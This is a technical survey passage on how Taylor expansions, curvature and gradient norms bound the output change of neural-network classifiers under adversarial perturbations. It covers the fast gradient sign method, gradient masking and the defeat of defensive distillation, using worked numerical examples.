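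Some quantities are stationary at every input by construction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a method that trains a network to keep its predicted probabilities stable near each training example. The method measures changes in these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The divergence between the predictions at x and x + δ is therefore smallest at δ = 0. If the divergence is differentiable there, its gradient with respect to δ is zero at that point for any network.

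We can check this on the toy classifier, whose probability for "panda" is 0.88 at (1, 1). The perturbation (−0.1, −0.1) lowers the margin from 2 to 1.71 and raises the divergence from 0 to 0.00475. A first-order expansion gives 0 for the perturbed divergence, and adding the second-order term, with the Hessian at δ = 0, gives 0.00472.

The method therefore uses the Hessian to find the worst perturbation. Under the second-order approximation, the worst perturbation in the ℓ2 ball points along the Hessian's leading eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature. For an image with 150,528 entries, the full Hessian would have about 22.7 billion entries. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which applies the same idea to classifying radio signals, estimates the product of the Hessian and one direction vector from the difference between two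 gradients. The gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so the estimate requires only one new gradient, computed a short distance from that point.

### Three different Hessians

A second-order argument can involve the Hessian at x, the Hessian at the intermediate point in the Lagrange form, or the largest Hessian in the ball. These three differ for the function u³ around u = 1, where the second derivative is 6u. A step of 0.5 from u = 1 raises the function from 1 to 3.375, an increase of 2.375. The slope of 3 at u = 1 gives a linear estimate of 1.5, so the remainder is 0.875.

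| Point | Second derivative | Half of it, times 0.5² |
|---|---|---|
| The original input, u = 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| The intermediate point, u = 7/6 | 7 | 0.875 |
| The steepest-curving point in the ball, u = 1.5 | 9 | 1.125 |

Backpropagation can compute the second derivative at the original input, but using that value here understates the remainder. The second derivative at the intermediate point gives the exact remainder, but we found that point only by first computing the true change. The point also moves with the perturbation. For a step of −0.5, it lies at u = 5/6, where the second derivative is 5. Only the largest value in the ball gives a bound we can state in advance for every perturbation, so M has to cover the whole ball.

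In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with a penalty based on a second-order expansion of the loss. They noted that the expansion is exact with the Hessian at the intermediate point, but that the Hessian at x may be a poor substitute if the curvature differs drastically between the two points, as it did in their early experiments. A later section covers functions of this kind. They instead computed the derivatives at a perturbed input inside the ball, which they describe as a heuristic. This gave a more useful approximation, but computing derivatives at one more point in the ball does not provide a bound.

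### Corners and the curvature bound

A ReLU network may have no useful M. For example, the slope of max(0, u) is 0 at u = −0.01 and 1 just beyond the corner, 0.01 away, so M must be at least 100. With M = 100 and r = 0.5, the bound is 12.5, but the true change is at most 0.49. M grows without limit as the starting point approaches the corner. Patil and colleagues exclude ReLU from their results because it is not twice differentiable, but they allow smooth approximations to it such as Swish.

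In *Adversarial LassoNet*, a method for selecting input features, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assumed a curvature bound for networks that include ReLU ones, on the grounds that ReLU, GELU and sigmoid are all Lipschitz. Being Lipschitz limits how fast a function's value changes, but its slope can still jump, as ReLU's does, and a curvature bound rules out such jumps. Their expansion gives the remainder only as O(ρ²), meaning at most an unspecified constant times the squared radius. For smooth activations, a finite constant exists on any ball. The O(ρ²) notation doesn't show that the constant can be arbitrarily large near a ReLU corner.

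Two other quantities bound the remainder even when the ball contains corners. One is the linearisation error, the largest absolute first-order remainder in the ball. Adding it to gr gives a valid bound on the output change for any function with a gradient at x, but finding it may be as hard as finding the largest output change. The other is D, the largest difference, in the dual norm, between the gradient at x and a gradient elsewhere in the ball. The first integral formula then gives |R(δ)| ≤ Dr, and the argument with shifted segments extends this bound to ReLU networks. In the corner example, D = 1 and the bound is 0.5, close to the true value of 0.49.

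Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, call a limit on this difference the fragility of the gradient. They trained classifiers to ignore features annotators had marked as irrelevant, including a grey patch in the corner of handwritten digits. For changes to the irrelevant features, the average fragility on these digits was 497 after ordinary training and 0.93 after training that kept the gradient with respect to the patch small throughout a ball. The gradient of an ordinary network can evidently change a great deal over the relevant distances.

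### What third-order terms add

Suppose we do use the Hessian at x, and want to know how far wrong it can be. *Tight Lower Bounds under Matched High-Order Hölder Smoothness and Uniform Convexity* (2026) gives the exact error of the second-order expansion:

∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ(H(x + tδ) − H(x))δ dt

If the Hessian changes by at most K per unit of distance, the integrand is at most (1 − t)tK‖δ‖³. The integral of (1 − t)t is 1/6, so the error is at most K‖δ‖³/6. With h for the norm of the Hessian at x, this gives a third bound on the change:

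gr + hr²/2 + Kr³/6

For u³ around u = 1, with r = 0.5, the first-, second- and third-order terms are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.125. They add up to 2.375, which is exactly the rise from 1 to 3.375.

The extra term is worthwhile if the curvature is low at x and grows slowly. If g = 0.1 and r = 0.5 as before, with h = 1 and K = 6, the Hessian's norm can grow to 4 at the edge of the ball, so we would still use M = 4 as the curvature bound. The bound using M is still 0.55, while the bound with the third-order term is 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.30.

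But K, like M, has to hold across the whole ball. Computing more derivatives at x only moves this requirement to a higher-order derivative. *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) includes a version of the cubic bound that needs the limit on the Hessian only within a stated radius, which suits a perturbation ball.

When the perturbation is known in advance, it is enough to bound the derivatives along one segment. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies this to an interpretability method. Activation patching replaces one of a network's internal activations and measures the effect on the output, and attribution patching saves compute by estimating that effect from a gradient. The paper writes the estimate's error as a Taylor remainder and uses the curvature along the patch to diagnose and correct it. To bound the remaining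 error, it assumes a bound on the Hessian's rate of change along that path alone. Someone defending against an attacker can't do the same, because the attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation.

Random perturbations cause a different difficulty, since Gaussian noise has no maximum size. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) explicitly assumes the cubic bound for noise added to the weights. It adds that if the assumption holds only in a neighbourhood, the case where the noise leaves that neighbourhood must be handled separately.

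### Remainders counted twice and remainders dropped

A constant that holds over the whole ball already accounts for every higher-order term, but papers sometimes add those terms again. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) bounds the change in a function of one variable by the slope at x times the radius, plus a term for each higher derivative up to some order. The bound is valid because it uses the maximum of each higher derivative over the interval rather than its value at x. It is looser than necessary, because the sum can stop after the second-derivative term.

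Ghitu and colleagues made a related mistake when they inferred from a gradient bound b throughout a ball of radius r that the Hessian "trivially" satisfies the same bound. The function sin(50u)/50 from earlier is a counterexample. Their final inequality, which limits the output change to br(1 + r/2), is still true because the mean-value inequality gives br without using the Hessian. They also argued that a rival training method was inferior because it omitted the extra term br²/2. That argument fails because the term is unnecessary, but this does not affect their experimental comparisons.

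Dropping the remainder is more serious, because the result may then be false. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) assumes that the ball is small enough for one gradient and one Hessian to describe the loss inside it. It then derives a step size for which moving against the sign of the gradient reduces the gradient's norm, and presents this result as approximate. The derivation is exact for a quadratic loss, but for a network, the new gradient can differ from the one predicted using the Hessian at x by up to K/2 times the squared length of the step. The reduction is therefore guaranteed only if the predicted reduction is larger than that error.

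Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, also rely on an expansion that omits the remainder. They look for confident factual errors in language models by adding noise to the input and measuring how the gradient with respect to the weights changes. Their theorem assumes that this gradient is zero without the noise, so the Hessian gives the leading term, and its bound on the change is only approximate. They call the theorem a rigorous justification of their method, which is too strong. Their measurements support the method better, with a correlation of 0.855 between the detector's score and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. However, the score is a product that includes the norm of the noise-free gradient, so every answer would score zero if that gradient were exactly zero, as the theorem assumes.

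## How the choice of norm and the number of inputs change the bound

The choice of norm for measuring the perturbation matters little for a function with one or two inputs. But a network that takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and replacing an ℓ2 ball with an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius can multiply the first-order term by 388 and the second-order term by 150,528.

### The fast gradient sign method

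Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. This ℓ∞ limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the first-order change g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ by setting δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each term is then ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε‖g‖₁.

When g is the gradient of the loss, Goodfellow and colleagues call this attack the fast gradient sign method. It fooled GoogLeNet in the example in the first section.

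For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly, because there is no remainder and the loss always rises as the margin falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a nonlinear network, the method only approximates the worst perturbation, but at the same ε it caused a network trained on all ten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

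### The same radius in two norms

Take a linear function with 150,528 weights, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Its gradient is the list of weights, which has an ℓ1 norm of about 1,505 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.88. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, the output can move by

1,505 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

In the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, it can move by only

3.88 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

The bounds differ because the ℓ2 ball is much smaller. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 4/255 can change one pixel value by 4/255, or all of them by about 0.00004 each. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.09. An ℓ2 ball of that radius also allows the output to change by 23.6.

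If each input instead moves by 4/255 with a random sign, the typical change in the output is only ε‖g‖₂, which is again about 0.06.

The factor of 388 between the two results is √d, where d is the number of inputs. This is the largest possible ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm, and a gradient reaches it when all its entries have the same absolute value. If only one input affects the output, the two norms are equal, and adding more inputs that don't affect the output leaves both unchanged.

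### The second-order term

The second-order term ½δᵀHδ is at most hr²/2, where h is the Hessian's spectral norm and r is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation δ. With d inputs, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε√d, so the bound becomes hε²d/2.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has d = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach 1.74 and the limit is about 1.5h. For an ℓ2 ball of radius 8/255, the limit would be about 0.0005h. A perturbation that is tiny in every pixel may therefore have a substantial second-order effect.

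Whether the second-order term reaches its limit of hε²d/2 in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε depends on how the curvature is distributed across the d inputs. The function (h/2)(x₁² + … + x_d²) reaches this limit at every corner of a ball around the origin. The function (h/2)x₁² has the same Hessian spectral norm, h, but curves along only one input, so its second-order term never exceeds hε²/2.

If the gradient's entries are all of similar size, the first-order term is about ε√d‖g‖₂. The second-order limit equals this term when ε√d = 2‖g‖₂/h, which is the crossover radius from the previous section measured as an ℓ2 length. With ‖g‖₂ = h = 1, that length is 2 for any number of inputs. Spread evenly over the image, a length of 2 is a change of about 9/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image but 1.3/255 in the larger photograph. So if h and ‖g‖₂ stay the same, the first-order estimate becomes unreliable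 at a smaller change per pixel value as images grow.

### Do gradients grow with the number of inputs?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if the average size of a weight is m, the worst change is εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that weights are usually smaller in networks with more inputs. Engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps the scores at a steady size. A typical weight on d inputs is then about 1/√d, so the worst change is about ε√d. In the linear example, the weights would be about 0.0026 instead of 0.01, and the output could move by 6.1 instead of 23.6. Doubling the image's width and height would quadruple d and double the worst change to 12.2.

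Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same scaling for deep ReLU networks of fully connected or convolutional layers at the start of training. They assumed that:

- every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same unit are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights;
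- every input reaches the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is only approximately true of convolutional layers near the edges of an image.

In the proof, the derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is the sum, over all active paths from that pixel to the score, of the product of the weights on each path. Different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. Each unit on a path contributes a factor of 2/n from the variance of its weight and ½ from its ReLU, or 1/n in total, where n is its number of inputs. Multiplying by the number of paths cancels every factor except the first layer's, so the expected square of the derivative is 1/d, where d is the number of input pixels.

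Each partial derivative is therefore about 1/√d, regardless of the network's depth and layer widths. As a result, the ℓ2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on d, but its ℓ1 norm grows as √d.

Training breaks the independence assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran experiments. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. On test images, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and attacks succeeded more often. Accuracy without an attack did not depend on the image size. Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to suffer. (A later section covers this kind of training and direct penalties on the ℓ1 norm.)

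Gradient norms on the training images fell during training and stopped depending on d, so measurements on those images alone would not have shown the effect. The gradients at the test images were also misleadingly small. In the networks for the largest images, they averaged about half the size of the gradients at nearby points, so the pointwise estimate accounted for only about half of the rise in loss under attack.

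Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception to the theorem. Its weights are 1/n for a block of n values, much smaller than the usual random weights of about 1/√n. In theory, a network that uses only average pooling to shrink its images has an ℓ1 gradient norm that does not grow with d. Trained networks with average pooling were harder to fool, but less so than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times larger than at the start of training. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

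### Objections and later findings

Copying pixels adds inputs without adding detail, so it may be a poor model of higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly addressed this by shrinking ImageNet photographs instead, and found much the same dependence on image size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a less regular pattern for images resized by interpolation. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also lower for very small images under every attack except one.

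Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on three collections of images, one of them AI-generated, with each image shrunk to four sizes. Larger images consistently needed smaller perturbations to fool the networks. For one network trained on adversarial examples, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images fell from 0.000242 at 64 pixels per side to 0.0000432 at 400.

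This is a 5.6-fold fall, while the number of inputs rose 39-fold. If the margins and the ℓ2 norms of their gradients had stayed the same, the required ℓ2 length would be constant, and the first-order argument would predict a 39-fold fall. The smaller fall is consistent with the earlier finding that adversarial training weakens the dependence on d.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some theories attribute it to the data. If each class of images is spread fairly evenly over a high-dimensional space, most images must lie close to a decision boundary, whichever classifier we use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Real images therefore violate the assumption of even spread, so bounds based on it are not useful for them. The experiments still do not show whether the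 cause is the networks' design or some other interaction between geometry and data.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give an explanation that does not depend on the initial weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, but they estimate that the images vary locally in only about 9 to 32 independent directions. In their model, the weights also respond to directions in which the data carry no useful signal. This response is harmless during training because it acts like a constant offset, but an attacker can exploit it. For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on well-separated clusters, they proved that the ℓ∞ radius needed for an attack tends to zero as the number of these unused directions grows, and copying pixels adds such directions.

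The dual-norm formula itself has predicted attacks on trained networks well. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let an attacker change only k randomly chosen inputs out of d. For a linear function, those inputs account on average for a fraction k/d of the gradient's ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ attacker who controls a tenth of the inputs should therefore need ten times the radius of one who controls them all, while an ℓ2 attacker should need about √10 times. Attack success on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet followed both rules closely. The pattern was less clear for ℓ1 attacks, where the dual norm is the gradient's largest entry rather than a sum over inputs. These experiments support the idea that networks behave almost linearly at the scale of an attack, but they do not test whether gradients grow with d, because d was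 fixed for each network.

### Using the first-order argument to prove vulnerability

A large gradient at x does not prove that a small perturbation can change the prediction. The function may flatten out before the output reaches zero, as tanh does, or the gradient may change direction. To rule out both cases, a proof of vulnerability needs a limit on how much the gradient changes within the ball.

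*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proved that for most random fully connected networks whose layers narrow from input to output, a perturbation of ℓ2 length about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output, where d is the number of inputs. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to change the sign in two-layer networks, including much wider ones. If x has length √d, the output and its gradient norm are both roughly constant, so a step of constant length should be enough.

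For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that the Hessian's spectral norm is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The second-order term is then negligible for a step of constant length. In an ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius, the bound on this term grows as √d instead of d, which is no faster than the first-order term grows. This Hessian argument doesn't work for ReLU, so they bound the change in the gradient directly.

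*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to convolutional networks. For any fixed input x whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights, one gradient step changes the sign of the output, and the step's ℓ2 length has a bound that does not depend on the number of inputs d. If most entries of x are not close to zero, the step is again of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear function needs a step of that order. The theorem requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and a fixed number of layers that do not widen too quickly.

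The proof establishes three facts about the network's output F, each with high probability:

1. |F(x)| is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient at x has ℓ2 norm at least C.
3. Within an ℓ2 distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from the one at x by at most C/3.

If F(x) is positive, a first-order estimate predicts that a step of length 2a/‖∇F(x)‖ against the gradient lowers the output by 2a. By the third fact, the slope along the step keeps at least two thirds of its initial size, so the output actually falls by at least 4a/3. Since F(x) was at most a, the output is now at most −a/3. For example, if a = 1 and the gradient norm equals C = 0.5, the step has length 4 and lowers the output by at least 1.33.

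This argument requires the gradient to stay large and keep pointing in nearly the same direction, so that its effects add up along the path. A safety certificate instead requires an upper limit on the gradient's norm throughout the ball.

To prove the third fact, Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. The first measures how far the layers can stretch a vector, and the second measures how much the slopes of the activations change within the ball. Both stay bounded as the image grows. The third factor is the largest influence that any one internal value has on the output, and it shrinks towards zero because the output depends on more values. A larger random network is therefore closer to linear over a step of fixed length.

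The theorem describes how the distance scales, but its constants are too loose to be useful for an ordinary photograph. For one convolutional layer with a common smooth version of ReLU, they guarantee only that the step is no longer than about 29,500, while a photograph with 150,528 entries between 0 and 1 has an ℓ2 length of at most 388. The actual step may be far shorter, because the proof uses a very low estimate of the gradient's norm.

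## When derivatives at the point are small but the function changes sharply nearby

A single gradient step fools a large random network because the gradient barely changes along the step. But in a trained network, the gradient and the Hessian at x can both be close to zero while the output changes greatly a short distance away. This can happen in a ReLU network because the slope jumps at its corners. It can also happen in a smooth function, such as tanh, when a flat stretch leads into a steep one. The usual training loss has this shape for any classifier that is confident and correct.

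### Jumps in slope

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The second-order expansion at x is therefore identical to the first-order one, and the whole remainder comes from the boundaries between linear pieces, where the gradient changes.

To calculate this remainder, follow the output h along a straight path, with t for the distance travelled. Suppose that the slope starts at s and jumps by J₁ at distance t₁, by J₂ at distance t₂, and so on. The first jump changes the slope for the rest of the path. By distance T, it has therefore changed the output by J₁(T − t₁). Adding the contributions of all the jumps before T gives

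h(T) = h(0) + sT + J₁(T − t₁) + J₂(T − t₂) + …

The first two terms are the Taylor expansion, and the others are the remainder. As in the integral formula for smooth functions, an early change of slope contributes more to the remainder than a late one of the same size.

The function f(t) = max(0, 50(t − 0.1)) is zero for all t ≤ 0.1, so its derivatives of every order are zero at t = 0, and a Taylor expansion of any order around that point predicts no change. But the slope jumps from 0 to 50 at t = 0.1, so f(0.2) = 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5.

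In a network with one hidden layer, the jumps in slope can be calculated directly from the weights. If a unit contributes a·max(0, w·x + b) to the output, then the slope along a path in direction v jumps by a|w·v| where w·x + b crosses zero, whether the unit switches on or off. Units whose output weights a have opposite signs change the slope in opposite directions, so their jumps may cancel.

Many small jumps in slope have the same effect as curvature when they share a sign. Suppose we join the points of the curve u² at u = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 with straight lines. The slope starts at 0.01 and jumps by 0.02 at each of 99 corners. Expanding at u = 0 gives a remainder of 0.99 at u = 1, compared with 1 for u² itself. The two functions are almost indistinguishable, but the second derivative of u² is 2, while that of the joined lines is zero almost everywhere.

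An input x almost never lands exactly on the corner of a ReLU, so Ma and colleagues, whose SOAR method penalises a second-order expansion of the loss, argue that the corner does little harm. But a path that starts at x can still cross the corner. In the example, every path from t = 0 to t = 0.2 crosses it at t = 0.1.

They also point out that they estimate the Hessian from the gradients at two points 0.01 apart instead of computing it exactly, so the estimate reflects any crease between those points. At t = 0 in the example, the estimate is still zero because the distance to the corner is ten times that spacing. A spacing of 0.15 would give a second derivative of 333 and predict a value of 6.7 at t = 0.2, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

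Smoothing the corner does not solve the problem. The softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, smoothly approximates the ReLU. With β = 100 in the same example, the slope at t = 0 is 0.0023 and the second derivative is 0.23. The second-order expansion gives 0.005 at t = 0.2, but the true value is still 5. The largest second derivative in the ball, 1,250 at t = 0.1, gives a valid bound of 25 on the change.

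### Linearisation error

The linearisation error reflects a corner once the ball around x extends past it, whereas the derivatives at x do not. For max(0, 50(t − 0.1)) at t = 0, the error is 0 in a ball of radius 0.1 and 5 in a ball of radius 0.2.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, built a robustness bound on a version of this quantity. They warned that a ReLU network's loss can rise rapidly under a very small perturbation even where its gradient is small. Their loss ℓ is the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so the classifier is right while ℓ is negative. They define

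ω(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·v, over all inputs x and all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

This quantity counts only errors that raise the loss, because errors that lower it help the defender. It also takes the worst case over every input x, so one number covers all images but may be far too large for most of them.

Write m for −ℓ(x), the smallest margin at x, and g for the dual norm of ∇ℓ(x). A perturbation of size at most ε raises the loss by at most gε + ω(ε). The prediction therefore cannot change within that distance if

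m > gε + ω(ε)

A small gradient helps only if the margin m is large enough and the linearisation error ω is small enough. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman measured a mean ℓ2 gradient norm of 3.05 and estimated ω(0.5) at 1.80. The network outputs probabilities, so m cannot exceed 1, and the bound guarantees nothing at a radius of 0.5, even for an image whose gradient is zero. For an ImageNet network, the mean gradient norm was 1.12 and the estimate of ω(0.5) was 0.017. At the same radius, an image with that gradient norm needs a margin of about 0.58, of which the first-order term accounts for 0.56.

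The bound is guaranteed only if ω is correct, and Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω by sampling. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the bound implied that ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 could cause errors on at most 19.4% of test images, but attacks caused errors on 24.9%.

### A confident classifier has a flat loss

Ma and colleagues used logistic regression to show how a smooth loss can hide a classifier's sensitivity. This classifier computes a score z = w·x from its weights w and gives the first of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the input does belong to that class, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its derivatives with respect to x are

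gradient = −(1 − p)w
Hessian = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

where wwᵀ is the matrix with entries wᵢwⱼ. A classifier that is right and confident has p close to 1. The factor 1 − p then makes both derivatives tiny, however large the weights are. This effect is called saturation.

Suppose the score is 10 and the weights have an ℓ2 norm of 20. Then 1 − p is about 0.000045, and so is the loss. The gradient has norm 0.000045 × 20 ≈ 0.0009, and the Hessian has spectral norm 0.000045 × 400 ≈ 0.018. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 pointing against the weights, the second-order expansion predicts a loss of

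0.000045 + 0.0009 + 0.018/2 ≈ 0.01

The perturbation lowers the score by 20, to −10. The loss is then log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10, which is a thousand times the prediction. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005.

Using higher derivatives at x would not fix the prediction. The Taylor series of this loss converges only for steps shorter than about 0.52, and for longer steps, adding terms eventually makes the prediction worse. The limit is 0.52 because log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is undefined at the complex scores ±πi, which are about 10.5 from a score of 10, and a step of 0.52 changes the score by about 10.5.

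The bounds that cover the whole ball still hold. The gradient norm is 20(1 − p), which grows from 0.0009 to almost 20 along the path, so the loss can rise by at most 20. The Hessian norm is 400p(1 − p), which peaks at 100 where the score is zero, halfway along the path. With M = 100, the curvature bound allows a rise of 0.0009 + 50, or about 50.

| Method | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|
| First-order expansion at x | 0.0009 |
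| Second-order expansion at x | 0.01 |
| True rise | 10 |
| Bound from L = 20 and M = 100 together | 18 |
| Bound from L = 20 | 20 |
| Bound from the gradient at x and M = 100 | 50 |

The loss of a trained network often has a similar shape. Ma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the loss followed a logistic curve along the line from a clean image to an attacked one.

### Expanding the score instead of the loss

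In this example, the score is a linear function of the input, so its first-order expansion is exact and gives 10 − 20 = −10. Putting −10 into the formula for the loss gives the correct value of 10. All the error in the earlier predictions came from approximating log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which we can compute directly.

The score also gives the exact distance at which the prediction changes, 10/20 = 0.5. The loss there is log 2, or about 0.69. A first-order estimate from the loss gradient at x would put the point where the loss reaches that value about 760 away.

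For the same reason, Weng and colleagues compute their robustness estimates from a network's scores rather than its probabilities. The scores of a deep network are still not linear, so their expansion has a remainder too. Hidden layers can also saturate if they use tanh or a similar activation. For example, the margin tanh(x) is saturated at x = 2 without any softmax.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a state in which a model's gradients are uninformative although damaging small perturbations exist. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, so the model may appear robust in tests. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses the term broadly, for gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. (Its main example is a staircase function, which a later section covers.)

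Some defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways in which this happens:

- the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, or makes the computed derivative wrong;
- it randomises the network or its input, which makes the gradient random too;
- it adds a long chain of computation, through which gradients can shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

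Training can also produce unintended masking. When Ma and colleagues penalised the derivatives at x itself, the resulting network classified 89% of images correctly under a direct gradient attack but only 3% under perturbations made for a different network.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), is the best-known defence that relied on saturation. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one pushes the top class's probability towards 1.

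The defender first trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities at the same high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Distillation at T = 100 appeared to be a very effective defense. An attack that altered a small number of pixels by large amounts succeeded 0.45% of the time on MNIST, down from 95.89% without distillation, and 5.11% of the time on CIFAR-10, down from 87.89%. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 before distillation.

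The 2015 paper explained this by noting that the derivative of a softmax output contains the factor 1/T, so for fixed scores, a higher temperature T makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. The paper suggested that the weights would preserve this lower sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, but said that this needed further formal analysis.

However, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the network learns during training to make its scores about T times larger, which offsets the division by T. On MNIST, the average ℓ1 norm of the scores was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large scores are no longer scaled down, so the softmax saturates.

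The toy classifier from the first section has a margin of 2 at (1, 1), with gradient (1, 2). If its scores become 100 times larger, the margin becomes 200 and its gradient becomes (100, 200). The loss gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by about −e⁻²⁰⁰, so its ℓ1 norm is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer would round this gradient to exactly zero, even though the margin is 100 times steeper. The original distillation experiments also used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so many of the reported gradients were at or beyond the limits of what the computer could represent.

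Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the scores by T before the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, their attack on the distilled network succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but they cautioned that they had tuned it for the distilled network.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, the correlation between the distillation temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. Distillation at T = 100 increased the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These increases are far smaller than the reduction in the gradients, which the original paper reported as a factor of up to 10³⁰.

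Attackers could also fool the distilled network without using its gradients. Perturbations that made an ordinary network very confident in the wrong class also worked on the distilled network, and at the highest confidence setting they succeeded every time.

The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after division by T. This result remained unexplained, but it shows that saturation cannot be the only reason the attack failed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) nevertheless accepted that attackers could evade the original defence, and proposed a revised version.

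### Shrinking the gradient and the margin together

Changing the temperature never changes the predicted class, so it can be used to test whether a smaller gradient means a more robust classifier. Suppose a two-class margin is linear, equals 2 at x and has a gradient with ℓ1 norm 3. The prediction then changes at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/3 from x, whatever the temperature.

Finlay and Oberman measure the output by the gap between the two classes' probabilities, which is tanh(m/2T) for a margin m. The table compares the gradient of this gap at x with the gradient's largest value in a ball that reaches the point where the prediction changes.

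| T | Gap at x | Gradient norm at x | Largest gradient norm in the ball | Gap / gradient at x | Gap / largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 150 | 10⁸⁴ | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

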